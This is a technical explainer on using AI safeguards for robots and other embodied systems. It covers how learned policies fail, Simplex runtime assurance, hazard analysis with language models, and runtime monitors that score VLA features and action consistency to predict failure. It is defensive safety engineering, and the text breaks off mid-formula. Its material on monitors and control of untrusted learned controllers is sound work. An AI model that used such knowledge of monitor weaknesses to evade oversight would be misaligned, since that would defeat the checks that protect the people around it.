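# Using AI to detect and reduce risks in robots and other embodied AI systems

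## How learned robots fail and where a safeguard can act

An embodied AI system is a machine with sensors and actuators whose physical behaviour depends on learned models. Robot arms, humanoids, drones and self-driving cars can all qualify. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for machines that couple learned perception and planning with physical action and feedback, which excludes an arm that repeats a fixed program. Most robots in use today are still of that older kind. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots at around 5 million and notes that most deployed robots do one repetitive job, such as spray-painting cars. Robots of the newer kind are still few, but their number is growing. The same paper cites a projection of about 82,000 humanoids shipped in 2026, compared with roughly 2,500 in 2024.

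The owner of a preprogrammed robot arm can fence off the space it moves through, because the arm makes only the motions in its program. A learned model has no such fixed set of motions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, attribute the problem to training, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the model behaves well on examples. Developers hope it will also behave well on similar cases, but no strong method guarantees this. Developers therefore surround the model with safeguards, which are components that detect, prevent or limit harm from it. Many of these safeguards are also AI models.

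A robot's policy is the learned model that turns what the robot senses into its next actions. In *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, Barak Or (2026) writes it as a probability distribution, $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_{\le t}, g)$, where a policy with learned parameters $\theta$ yields an action $a_t$ given a goal $g$ and all observations $o$ up to time $t$. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images and text but outputs text, so it can write a plan or judge a scene without moving anything. A world model predicts what the sensors will show after a given action, so developers can test a motion before the robot makes it. The formula for a policy has no term for safety, so an action can be highly probable under $\pi_\theta$ and still be dangerous.

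### One instruction, from camera to motor

Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoid robots bring coffee to residents. Suppose a resident in an armchair asks for a cup.

The robot's cameras and joint sensors first produce observations. An image gives good evidence of the cup's position and shape, but it can leave mass, friction and contact uncertain (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Physical AI*), so the robot may have to guess how full the cup is. The reaching arm can also block the camera's view. Learned perception can fail after changes that look minor to a person. In one set of tests that Gao and colleagues review, changing the camera viewpoint cut the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA, from 95.3% to 16.8%.

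The robot forms a plan from its observations and the instruction: fetch the cup, carry it to the armchair, and hand it over. A VLM may write out these steps, or a VLA may leave them implicit in its motions. Feng and colleagues stress that a plan can be dangerous even if it contains no harmful words. For example, "hand the resident the cup" is dangerous if the coffee is scalding and the resident's hands shake. Some policies barely use the instruction. Gao and colleagues describe a benchmark on which models that had scored above 90% fell to 0.0% once testers varied objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. The models' actions often stayed the same when the inputs changed, which suggests that the models had memorised sequences of actions.

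Next the policy issues motion commands, usually in a short sequence called an action chunk. The VLA π0 predicts 50 actions at a time and computes a new chunk after the robot has executed 16 or 25 of them, depending on the control rate. The robot therefore moves for 0.8 or 0.5 seconds based on a single observation. If the resident leans forward during that time, the arm keeps moving toward the hand's earlier position unless another component interrupts it.

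Finally, a controller turns the commands into motor currents. At this stage, the gripper may close without securing the cup, or a command may arrive late. The controller can enforce limits on speed and joint angle, but it will still move the robot towards the wrong place if the motion stays within those limits.

All of these faults can have the same visible result. Gao and colleagues give the example of a missed grasp, which could come from an outdated position estimate, an unsuitable grip or late execution. Telling these causes apart requires evidence from each component. Faults can also pass through every stage without tripping a check, which Or, who heads the company STATE16, calls a silent failure. In Or's hypothetical example, a warehouse robot has an out-of-date map. The planner proposes a shortcut through an aisle that the map shows as clear. A check on the instruction finds nothing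 malicious in "move to the target pallet", and the motor controller accepts the speed command because it treats the map as valid. No stage checks whether the map still matches the aisle.

### Task failure, hazard and harm

A robot that drops the cup in an empty room fails at its task but endangers nobody. A hazard is a state that can lead to harm, such as a robot holding a full cup loosely over the resident's lap. If the drink spills and scalds the resident, that is harm. This distinction is old in control engineering. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) divided a machine's states into operational, hazardous and "mishap" states, the last being those in which damage or injury occurs. They measured the safety margin as the distance between the operational states and the mishap states.

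Robots often complete tasks unsafely. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark that attaches a safety requirement to each manipulation task, tested four policies and found that 70.84% of the successful rollouts (recorded attempts from start to finish) broke the requirement. Changing the prompt lowered the figure only to 69.98%. These results show that a success label is little guide to how a robot completed the task. They do not estimate how often robots are unsafe in ordinary use, because the scenes were designed to test safety and a broken requirement is not the same as an injury. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) gives examples of successful but unsafe rollouts. In one, the contact force spiked and subsided within a single control step. In another, the robot shoved aside an object unrelated to the task.

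Researchers score most published failure detectors on task failure, so a high score does not show that a detector catches unsafe successes. *FailBench* (2026), for instance, collects 2,197 robot attempts from fourteen public sources and labels each one only as a success or a failure. At the rates in *SafeStage*, about 337 of 1,000 rollouts would complete the task, and 239 of those would break the safety requirement. A perfect detector of task failure would flag the 663 failures but none of the 239 unsafe successes.

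A monitor that caught those 239 successful rollouts would score badly, with a false alarm rate of about 71%, because that rate is usually defined as the share of successful rollouts in which the monitor raises an alarm. A detection rate therefore measures the share of failed tasks caught. To estimate injuries prevented from it, we would also need to know how many of the failures were dangerous, whether the alarms came early enough, and whether the response worked.

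### Five places to intervene

Even a very good policy regularly makes errors. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Most would probably be harmless, like a fumbled grasp that the robot repeats. But if one mistake in a hundred were hazardous (an illustrative figure), each robot would create a hazard every day. Raising reliability to 99.99% would still leave one mistake per robot per day.

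Developers can act on those mistakes at five places.

| Where | What happens there | In the hot-drink task |
|---|---|---|
| Before accepting a plan | A plan check compares the instruction and the steps with safety rules and physical limits | Rejects handing an open cup to someone who is lying down |
| Before sending a motion | A safety filter passes a proposed action or replaces it with a safe one | Slows the arm near the resident's face |
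| During execution | A runtime monitor watches the machine and raises an alarm | Detects that the cup is slipping |
| After an alarm | A fallback takes over, such as stopping, retreating or calling a person | Sets the cup down on the nearest table |
| Across machines in service | Engineers compare records from many machines and correct recurring faults | Find that one design of cup slips in every building |

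A safeguard that rejects a plan acts before anything can spill, but it also has the least information. The plan may be sound when the robot leaves the kitchen and unsafe by the time it reaches the armchair, because an object has slipped, a person has stepped in or a sensor has failed. Gao and colleagues conclude that a plan check cannot replace checks on individual commands. When a monitor raises an alarm, it prevents harm only if some component has the authority to intervene and a safe action is still available. Stopping is not always safe, since a legged robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over.

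### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Long before VLAs existed, engineers had developed runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a capable, untrusted one. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case from May 2016 in which the untrusted controller was human. An F-16 student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

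The Simplex architecture, the best-known form of runtime assurance, lets a new controller run a plant, checks the plant's physical state against a safety specification, and keeps a safety controller in reserve. It grew out of a problem that Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi described in factories, which kept outdated control software because a bad upgrade could halt production. The standard protection was to run copies of the software on several computers and take a majority vote, but this did not help because the copies share design errors. Upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect, while upgrading the majority exposes the plant to any bug in the new version. In a demonstration of Simplex, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote its control software and inserted bugs they had chosen. The designers reported that these changes could improve the control but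 could not degrade it.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explained it with sorting. Suppose programmers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one safely if they set a time limit, check that its output is sorted, and fall back on the slow program if either test fails. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller is meant to stay within the range that a secondary controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can handle.

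A robot has no equivalent of checking that a list is in order, since it may be impossible to determine whether a given motor command is correct. Simplex tests something weaker, namely whether the state that would follow the command is still one from which the simple controller can recover. This is stricter than asking whether anything has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues separate the constraint set $C_A$, the states that break no rule now, from a safe set $C_S$ inside it, which the system can stay in for good:

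$$x(t_0) \in C_S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in C_S \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_0.$$

A car two feet from a wall and driving toward it at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, so it is in $C_A$, but it is outside $C_S$ because no brake can stop it in time. The monitor has to switch controllers before the car leaves $C_S$.

The Simplex design is attractive for learned policies because its safety argument does not depend on the policy. Verification gets no harder as the capable controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it after each retraining. Researchers still build on the design. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) bases its runtime layer on Simplex. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) treats a vision-language-action (VLA) driving model as the untrusted controller and uses a monitor to check whether the predicted path agrees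 with the commanded direction.

The capable controller may operate only where engineers have certified that the backup can recover. If they certify too small a region, the backup takes over needlessly. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge this region for mobile robots by switching among several backup controllers. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults and when they used a policy trained to imitate demonstrations.

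### Why safeguards need learning, and what it costs

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi assumed that a monitor can observe the state of the system being controlled. That is reasonable for a pendulum, because a sensor can measure its angle. But a spill on the floor or a child's toy on the stairs appears as a pattern in an image, and nobody can write a rule over pixels that picks out every spill. Learned models can recognise such hazards, which is the main reason to use them in safeguards.

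Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards that depend on learned perception from those that don't. Conventional software can keep a drone inside permitted airspace, because ordinary navigation supplies the drone's position and ordinary guidance can override the AI. The guard on a self-driving car may apply well-verified rules about distance and braking, but it relies on learned perception to locate pedestrians. If the guard and the driving system share the same picture of the scene and that picture omits a pedestrian, the guard won't protect that pedestrian.

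Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate unreliable perception with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. The label then alternated between "other" and "vehicle" before changing to "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again. The tracking software never established a path for her. Bloomfield and Rushby call the car's method of combining sensors particularly poor and say that better ones have replaced it, though nobody yet knows how to provide assurance for those either.

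*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison between two versions of learned safety filters, one given the true state of the scene and the other given camera images and language. The filters with the true state consistently allowed higher task success, with comparable or fewer collisions. The camera-based filters enforced the stated constraints to a meaningful degree, but their collision rates stayed high on two of the tasks.

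Adding a second learned model reduces failures less than multiplying the two failure rates suggests. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no feasible test can establish this, and that some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) raises the same objection to duplicating learned components. If the robot that makes 100 mistakes a day has a safeguard that catches 90% of them, ten get through. But if 40 of the 100 come from scenes that both models misread, the safeguard misses all 40 plus a tenth of the other 60, and 46 get through.

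Designers can reduce the overlap by giving the safeguard its own sensors or an easier task. A driving policy has to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian to predict where each will go, but a safeguard could detect objects without classifying them and keep a wide margin around each. Bloomfield and Rushby favour putting a learned safeguard of this kind between the policy and a conventional emergency brake. In their example, the policy classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. With no other safeguard, the emergency brake would stop the car hard at close range. The learned safeguard detects only an obstruction and changes lanes well before that. The safety case then rests on the brake, and designers need to show only that the learned safeguard keeps emergency stops rare. This scheme needs a simple action that is nearly always safe. Braking comes close to that for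 a car, but a robot holding a full cup over someone's lap has no obvious equivalent.

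## Specifying the hazards and the time available to react

Before engineers choose a safeguard for the coffee-carrying robot, they use hazard analysis to work out what the safeguard must prevent, what it can measure and how quickly it must act. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the core of safety engineering is to identify every harm a system could cause and estimate its severity and probability, which together give the risk. Engineers then add safeguards until the remaining risk is below the level society tolerates. Both that level and the severity of a harm depend on the setting. For example, a spill that ruins a shirt in an office could put a frail resident in hospital.

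### Listing hazards with STPA

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly start from component failures. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at MIT, starts from commands and feedback instead, because accidents can also happen when every component works as designed. This suits learned policies, which can act unsafely without any component failing, as when a robot arm keeps moving toward the place where a hand used to be.

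*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises STPA in four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw a diagram of the controllers and their commands, look for ways each command could be unsafe, and then work out what could cause each unsafe command. In the third step, they consider four possibilities for every command: the controller fails to give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

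For the care-home robot, one row for each possibility might look like this. The times are illustrative.

| Type | Unsafe control action | What the safeguard must observe | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Robot does not call off the handover after the resident falls asleep | The resident's posture and eyes | About 5 s, on a 5 m walk at 1 m/s |
| Wrong situation | Arm extends while the resident leans forward | Distance from the arm and cup to the nearest part of the body | A few tenths of a second |
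| Too early | Gripper opens before the resident is holding the cup | Pull on the cup, measured at the wrist | None after release |
| Too long | Arm keeps pushing after the cup meets the hand | Contact force | Hundredths of a second |

In the third row, there is no time to react after the gripper releases the cup, because a cup falls 30 cm in a quarter of a second. The safeguard therefore has to check the resident's grip before the gripper opens.

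Analysts can easily choose the wrong thing to observe. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) compared a dangerous and a harmless handover by the same robot arm. The arm moved identically in both, so hazard scores based on its speed were almost the same. The handovers differed in the arm's distance from the person, which a monitor that measured only speed would have missed.

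Four rows are far from a complete analysis. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events involving people and humanoids into twelve kinds of accident. Crushing or pinching at handover and dropped objects together make up 18% of the events. The largest group, at 14%, is the robot falling onto a person. Analysts can use these counts to check for missing rows, but not to estimate the chance of an accident per hour of use.

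A safeguard can also create a hazard. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot delivering hot soup while a child plays nearby. If the child runs in front of the robot, an emergency stop may prevent a collision but throw the soup over the child. The stop command therefore needs its own rows in the table.

### Using language models to find hazards

The tables grow quickly. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios leading to harm. The analysis is harder for home robots because they have no fixed list of functions, and each new instruction can combine a different task, object and bystander. One response is to repeat the analysis for every instruction, as in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), where a language model checks each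 command for hazards before the robot plans, using a description of the scene and of the person the robot serves.

Language models can quickly generate a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the process industries that examines what happens when a plant deviates from its intended operation. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes, but note that few industrial reference datasets exist to check such output against.

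Most studies measure whether the hazards a model proposes are real, but not how many real hazards it misses, which also matters. Their results vary widely. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 unsafe control actions for an aircraft braking system. Annotators judged 39 correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five wrong. The model seemed to do even better on scenarios leading to harm, with 49 of 50 rated correct and useful. But 22 of those 50 concerned hazards borrowed from other examples, such as a satellite that cannot collect data, and the annotators accepted all 22. The braking example also comes from a public handbook that may have been in the model's training data.

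In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same piping diagram and compared their HAZOP worksheets with an expert's. The text similarity scores all exceeded 86%, but only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid.

There is much less evidence on how many expert-found hazards the models recover. *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly* reports a hazard recall of 92 out of 100 for its best system, which gave GPT-4.1 access to safety standards and a structured map of their contents. The study introduced its own safety metrics, so the figure is hard to compare with others. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) found that recall levelled off at around 92% with repeated prompting, but its models were extracting answers from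 a document, which is easier than noticing a hazard that nobody has written down. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* found that, on a small collaborative manufacturing case, a workflow with fixed review points beat an off-the-shelf model but was less complete than experts working alone.

The largest test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), collected 3,000 industrial hazard cases from car safety and tested nine models. The models usually named the people at risk, but the best score for matching the expert's causal chain was 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models also assigned each hazard a risk class based on its severity, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. The best score on this task was 0.261 out of 1, and a handful of simple rules outperformed 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Of the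 hazards that needed special safety measures, the models classed 14.9% as needing none, and this rose to 41.0% when they were asked to write out their reasoning.

Some of the errors concerned time. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 m ahead of a car that was slowing from 40 km/h. Experts rated this easy to control, because the car would take about three seconds to cover 33 m even without braking. The model rated it hard to control, apparently because of how bad a collision would be. The models also estimated how long a fault could last before causing harm, and their average errors ranged from 314 to 639, presumably in milliseconds. Errors that large could exceed the time available to prevent contact. The scores may not carry over to robots, because all 3,000 cases involve the same malfunction, unintended drive force. Newer models may also do better.

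Chen and colleagues tried to improve the hazard scenarios a model wrote for home robots by giving it physical facts, such as that a child may change direction suddenly. In a blind review, three people scored 108 scenarios on a 10-point scale. This method averaged 7.3 for uncovering rare or hidden risks, compared with 6.4 for a plain prompt and 5.3 for a prompt that asked for step-by-step physical reasoning. The reviewers called some of the step-by-step output "Correct Nonsense"; in one scenario about delivering hot water, it repeated the risk of slipping six times. An AI judge scored the scenarios about 1.5 points higher than people did. The study did not measure how many hazards the method missed that an expert would have found.

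Experts therefore need to review a model's list of hazards, but review may not be enough. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that engineers who read the model's analysis first spend their time checking it and look less for what is missing. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers alone would find 80% of the hazards, a model alone would find 50%, and the two work independently. Their combined lists would cover 90%. If reading the model's list first halved what the engineers found to 40%, the combined lists would cover only 70%, less than the engineers would have found without the model. The argument is theoretical, though it draws on experiments about automation bias in other kinds of work. It still supports the simple precaution of having engineers write their own list before they see the model's.

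Software can also stop a model from skipping rows. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. The resulting table is complete only for the commands in the diagram, so if the diagram omits the emergency stop, the table will also omit the hazards linked to it, such as the spilled soup.

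### How much distance a reaction needs

For hazards involving contact, engineers can calculate the time available from distances and speeds. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people, does this with a protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before it reaches the person. ISO incorporated the specification's material on collaborative robots into its 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, so installers should take the exact terms and margins from that standard. With constant speeds, the formula is

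$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + S_s + C + Z.$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds at which the person and the robot approach each other. $T_r$ is the reaction time, from the moment the danger arises until braking begins, and $T_s$ is the time the robot then takes to stop. $S_s$ is its braking distance. $C$ allows for a hand or arm that reaches in before the sensor detects it, and $Z$ allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

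Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s toward a robot that is moving at 1.0 m/s and needs 0.3 s and 0.15 m to stop. With both margins set to zero, the distances are:

| Reaction time | Person's travel | Robot's travel before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.89 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.28 m | 0.50 m | 0.15 m | 1.93 m |
| 2 s | 3.68 m | 2.00 m | 0.15 m | 5.83 m |

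Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm to the distance needed. Slowing the robot has limited benefit, because the person alone covers 3.2 m during a two-second reaction. If furniture limits the robot's view to 3 m, it has at most 0.91 s to react, and any added margins shorten that time.

Calculating the distance a robot needs to stop safely without including a person's movement towards it gives a result that is far too small. For a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s and braking at 1.6 m/s², Or calculates a stopping distance of 0.95 m, including a 0.2 m margin. That is enough for a stationary pallet, but a person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers another 1.6 m in the second the robot takes to react and stop, so the distance needed rises to 2.55 m.

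The coffee also limits how hard the robot can brake. Stopping from 1.0 m/s in 0.3 s requires a deceleration of 3.3 m/s². In a cup 8 cm across, that would raise the coffee by about 1.4 cm at one edge, enough to spill if the cup were filled to 1 cm below the rim. Sloshing can roughly double the rise, so a safer limit for this cup is about 1.2 m/s². The robot then needs 0.83 s and 0.42 m to stop, and the separation distance for a 0.1 s reaction grows from 0.89 m to about 2.0 m. Chen and colleagues' system proposed a similar limit on deceleration for a robot carrying hot soup, but engineers still had to supply the number.

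The robot can't hand over a cup while staying two metres away. For intended contact, ISO/TS 15066 also limits force and pressure, and Feng and colleagues trace these limits to what the human body can physically tolerate. The limits address bruises and crushing, but a nudge well within them could still tip hot coffee into someone's lap, so the handover needs its own checks on grip and tilt.

### Assigning hazards by reaction time

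A safeguard is fast enough for a hazard if its worst-case reaction time plus the time the response takes is shorter than the time until harm. The worst-case reaction time can be much longer than the model's running time. Suppose a VLM takes 2 s to process an image and starts on a new one only when it has finished the last. If the resident falls asleep just after the camera takes a picture, nearly 2 s pass before the next picture and another 2 s before its result. This leaves the robot about one second to stop out of the 5 s in the first row of the hazard table, which is tight but feasible. The same model is too slow to serve as an alarm for the hazards in the other three rows.

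Slow models with broad knowledge therefore suit hazards that develop over several seconds, such as a sleeping resident, a wet floor further down the corridor or a cup filled too high. Contact and collision need fast, simple checks on distance, force or grip that can interrupt the policy. Without that interruption, a robot that executes 0.8 s of motion from one observation, as π0 can, would lose 2.1 m of separation at the speeds above before it responded to anything new.

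The same hazard can move from one group to the other. In the worst case, the VLM takes nearly 4 s to react, which requires about 11 m of separation at the speeds above. It can therefore react in time to a child 12 m away but not to one a metre away. Engineers should assign hazards to groups by the time remaining, and a fast check should cover anything that could come close.

Fast checks use very little information, however. A distance sensor cannot distinguish a cup of scalding coffee from an empty one. A slow model can compensate by setting the limits in advance. While the robot is still in the kitchen, the VLM can recognise a full, steaming cup and lower the maximum speed and deceleration, which a simple controller then enforces hundreds of times a second. The cautious limits should be the default, and the model should relax them only after confirming that the cup is empty, so that a late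 answer delays the robot without exposing anyone to a scald.

### Why "detect anomalies" is not a specification

Tetteh and colleagues list vague constraints, such as "the system should be safe", among the common faults of model-written hazard analyses. People write vague requirements too. For a runtime monitor, they may write "detect anomalies" because it seems to cover hazards that nobody has thought of.

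Suppose a monitor built to that requirement raises an alarm in 20 of 100 recorded deliveries. One tester counts every unfamiliar event as an anomaly, including a cat in the corridor and a cup held by its rim. The tester finds 25 anomalies, of which the monitor flagged 18, and reports a detection rate of 72%. A second tester counts only events that could have hurt the resident, finds five, of which the monitor flagged one, and reports 20%. Both testers followed the requirement, which gives no basis for choosing between their results. It also sets no deadline, so an alarm raised after the coffee has spilled counts as a success.

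For a slipping cup, a row of the hazard table might give this requirement: "When the cup is within 0.5 m of a person and moves more than 3 mm relative to the fingers, raise an alarm within 0.05 s." Engineers can attach a cup to a test rig, make it slip a few hundred times, and count the late and missed alarms. They can then run normal deliveries and count the false alarms. These tests can also show whether the numbers in the requirement need correcting, perhaps because a smooth cup that has slipped 3 mm is already too late to save.

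A general anomaly detector may still be worth adding for hazards missing from the table. Its developers can report how many unusual events it catches in a specified test set, but they cannot infer from that score how well it will catch events unlike those in the set. It therefore should not be the only protection against any hazard the analysts have already identified.

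## Detecting failure from the robot model's own signals

Before robots ran on learned policies, engineers built monitors for perception networks, the models that pick out pedestrians, lanes or landing sites in camera images from cars and drones. Such a monitor may check the network's confidence, how far its internal state lies from anything in the training data, or whether its answers agree from one frame to the next. The Uber test car in Arizona would have failed the last check, because its software relabelled the same pedestrian several times in under six seconds. But a perception monitor checks only the network's description of the scene, so it cannot detect that a robot is about to close its gripper too early on a cup it has located correctly. Monitors for policies apply similar checks to actions as well. Many of them add little computation, because the policy has already computed most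 of what they need.

Researchers usually evaluate these monitors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. An ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. "Failure" here means that the robot failed at its task, whether or not it caused harm.

### Unfamiliar features

A policy converts its camera images and instruction into long lists of numbers, called features, from which its last layer calculates the action. In normal operation these lists stay within a characteristic region, and a monitor can measure how far the current list lies outside it. Straight-line distance is a poor measure, because some features vary more than others and many rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

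$$D^2 = (f-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu).$$

Here $f$ is the current list of features, $\mu$ is its average over the training data, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies and how they vary together. Suppose one feature grows as the gripper nears the cup, another grows as the cup gets larger in the wrist camera, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, $D^2$ is 4.2. If the first is two standard deviations above average and the second is two below, so that the gripper seems close but the cup looks small, $D^2$ is 80. The second value is much larger because that combination almost never occurs in training, even though both points are the same straight-line distance from the average.

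*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) adapts this measure from image classifiers to VLAs. Many VLAs generate an action by starting from random noise and refining it, so their features differ between runs even when the scene is identical. VLA-FAIL removes this variation by always computing the features from the same noise sample. It keeps a separate average and covariance for each position in the action chunk and uses the largest distance as its score. Preparation took about an hour per policy on one task and requires the policy's fine-tuning data.

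The Mahalanobis distance treats the familiar region as a single oval cloud, whereas a learned density score can follow a more irregular shape. FAIL-Detect, which Chen Xu and colleagues published in 2025, learns such a score from successful rollouts alone. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, describe how it works. A network learns a flow $v$ that gradually turns random noise into realistic features. To score new features $e$, FAIL-Detect runs the flow backwards to find the noise $z$ that would have produced them:

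$$z = e - \int_0^1 v(x_u, u)\,du \quad (x_1 = e), \qquad s = \lVert z \rVert^2.$$

Unfamiliar features get a high score because they tend to map back to values far from the centre, whereas familiar ones map back to ordinary noise. Römer and colleagues' own system, FIPER, measures novelty with two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to copy its output on successful rollouts. The score is the size of the copying error, which is larger on unfamiliar observations.

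These scores are all less reliable on new tasks, because a policy may succeed in an unfamiliar scene, such as one with a cup of a new colour. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors on six simulated tasks, first training them on all six, then training them on three and testing on the other three. FAIL-Detect's ROC-AUC fell from 0.904 to 0.634, and that of FIPER's novelty score fell from 0.874 to 0.661.

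### Inconsistent actions

Because π0 replans after executing only 16 or 25 of its 50 planned actions, it predicts the other 34 or 25 twice, the second time from a newer observation. When a task is going well the two predictions roughly agree, and when the policy is failing they often diverge. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, measure the disagreement as a mean squared error:

$$\mathrm{TCE}_t = \frac{1}{(H-s)\,D}\sum_{i=0}^{H-s-1} \big\lVert a_{t+i\mid t-s} - a_{t+i\mid t} \big\rVert^2.$$

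A chunk has $H$ actions of $D$ numbers each, and the robot executes $s$ of them before replanning. The action for time $k$ in the plan made at time $t$ is $a_{k\mid t}$.

VLA-FAIL divides the disagreement by the distance the hand is about to move. A disagreement of 1 cm scores 0.05 during a 20 cm reach but 0.5 during the last 2 cm of setting a cup down, where it matters more. Since a robot may have a good reason to change its plan once, the monitor also smooths the score, giving each new score a weight of 10% and the previous smoothed score 90%. Starting from zero, a single score of 1 raises the smoothed score to 0.1, while ten in a row raise it to 0.65.

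STAC is the statistical half of Sentinel, a monitor that Agia, Sinha and colleagues presented in 2024. It compares whole distributions of actions instead of single plans. At every step it samples many possible action chunks from the policy, 256 in the original work, and measures how much the overlapping parts of successive distributions differ. This helps when there are several good ways to do a task. For example, a robot might pass a chair on the left in one sampled plan and on the right in the next, although nothing is wrong. STAC can still mislead when the robot commits to one side, because the distribution suddenly narrows and, as Römer and colleagues found, STAC tends to register this as uncertainty.

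FIPER avoids this by using entropy to measure how scattered the sampled actions are at a single moment. Suppose five of ten samples place the hand 10 cm to the left of a line and the other five place it 10 cm to the right. Their variance is 100 cm², but their entropy is only 1 bit, since the policy has two clear options. If the samples are instead spread evenly from 9 cm left to 9 cm right, the variance falls to 33 cm² while the entropy, with bins 2 cm wide, rises to 3.3 bits. Entropy is correctly higher for the second policy, which is less certain.

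Drawing many samples slows the policy, which then acts on older observations, so the monitor could itself cause failures. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found that generating ten samples instead of one slowed π0 by a factor of 1.5 and π0-FAST, a variant that outputs its actions as tokens, by a factor of 2.2. The benefit also varies greatly between policies. With ten samples, STAC was the best detector they tested on new tasks for π0-FAST, with a ROC-AUC of 0.853, but it scored 0.479 on π0, no better than chance. More samples might have helped, but VLA-FAIL's disagreement score, which needs only the plans the robot has already made, beat a 32-sample version of STAC on nearly all of Seligmann and colleagues' real-world tasks.

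### Training a probe on failures

SAFE predicts task failure with a probe, a small model trained to predict something from the features of a larger one. The paper first plotted the features of the robot policy π0-FAST on ten simulated tasks and found that those of failing rollouts moved into the same region whatever the task. In one example, the features entered this "failure zone" when the robot dropped a pot. If failures on different tasks produce similar features, a probe trained on some tasks should work on others.

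SAFE processes each new action chunk in four steps:

1. It copies the features from the policy's last layer and combines them, for example by averaging, into one vector $e_t$.
2. A two-layer network $g$ reduces the vector to one number, and a sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps this to a value between 0 and 1.
3. It adds the value to a running risk score, $s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$.
4. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold for that point in the rollout, which conformal prediction sets from past successes.

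Suppose the network outputs 0.1 at each step of a normal coffee delivery, so the score reaches 5 after 50 steps. If the cup then slips and the output jumps to 0.8, the score after ten more steps is 13, compared with 6 in a normal delivery. The score can never fall, so once it passes the threshold, it stays above it until the threshold rises far enough, even if the robot recovers its grip.

For training, people label each rollout only as a success or a failure and do not have to mark when things went wrong. The training loss is

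$$L = \sum_i \Big[\, y_i \sum_t (t - s_t) + (1-y_i)\sum_t s_t \Big],$$

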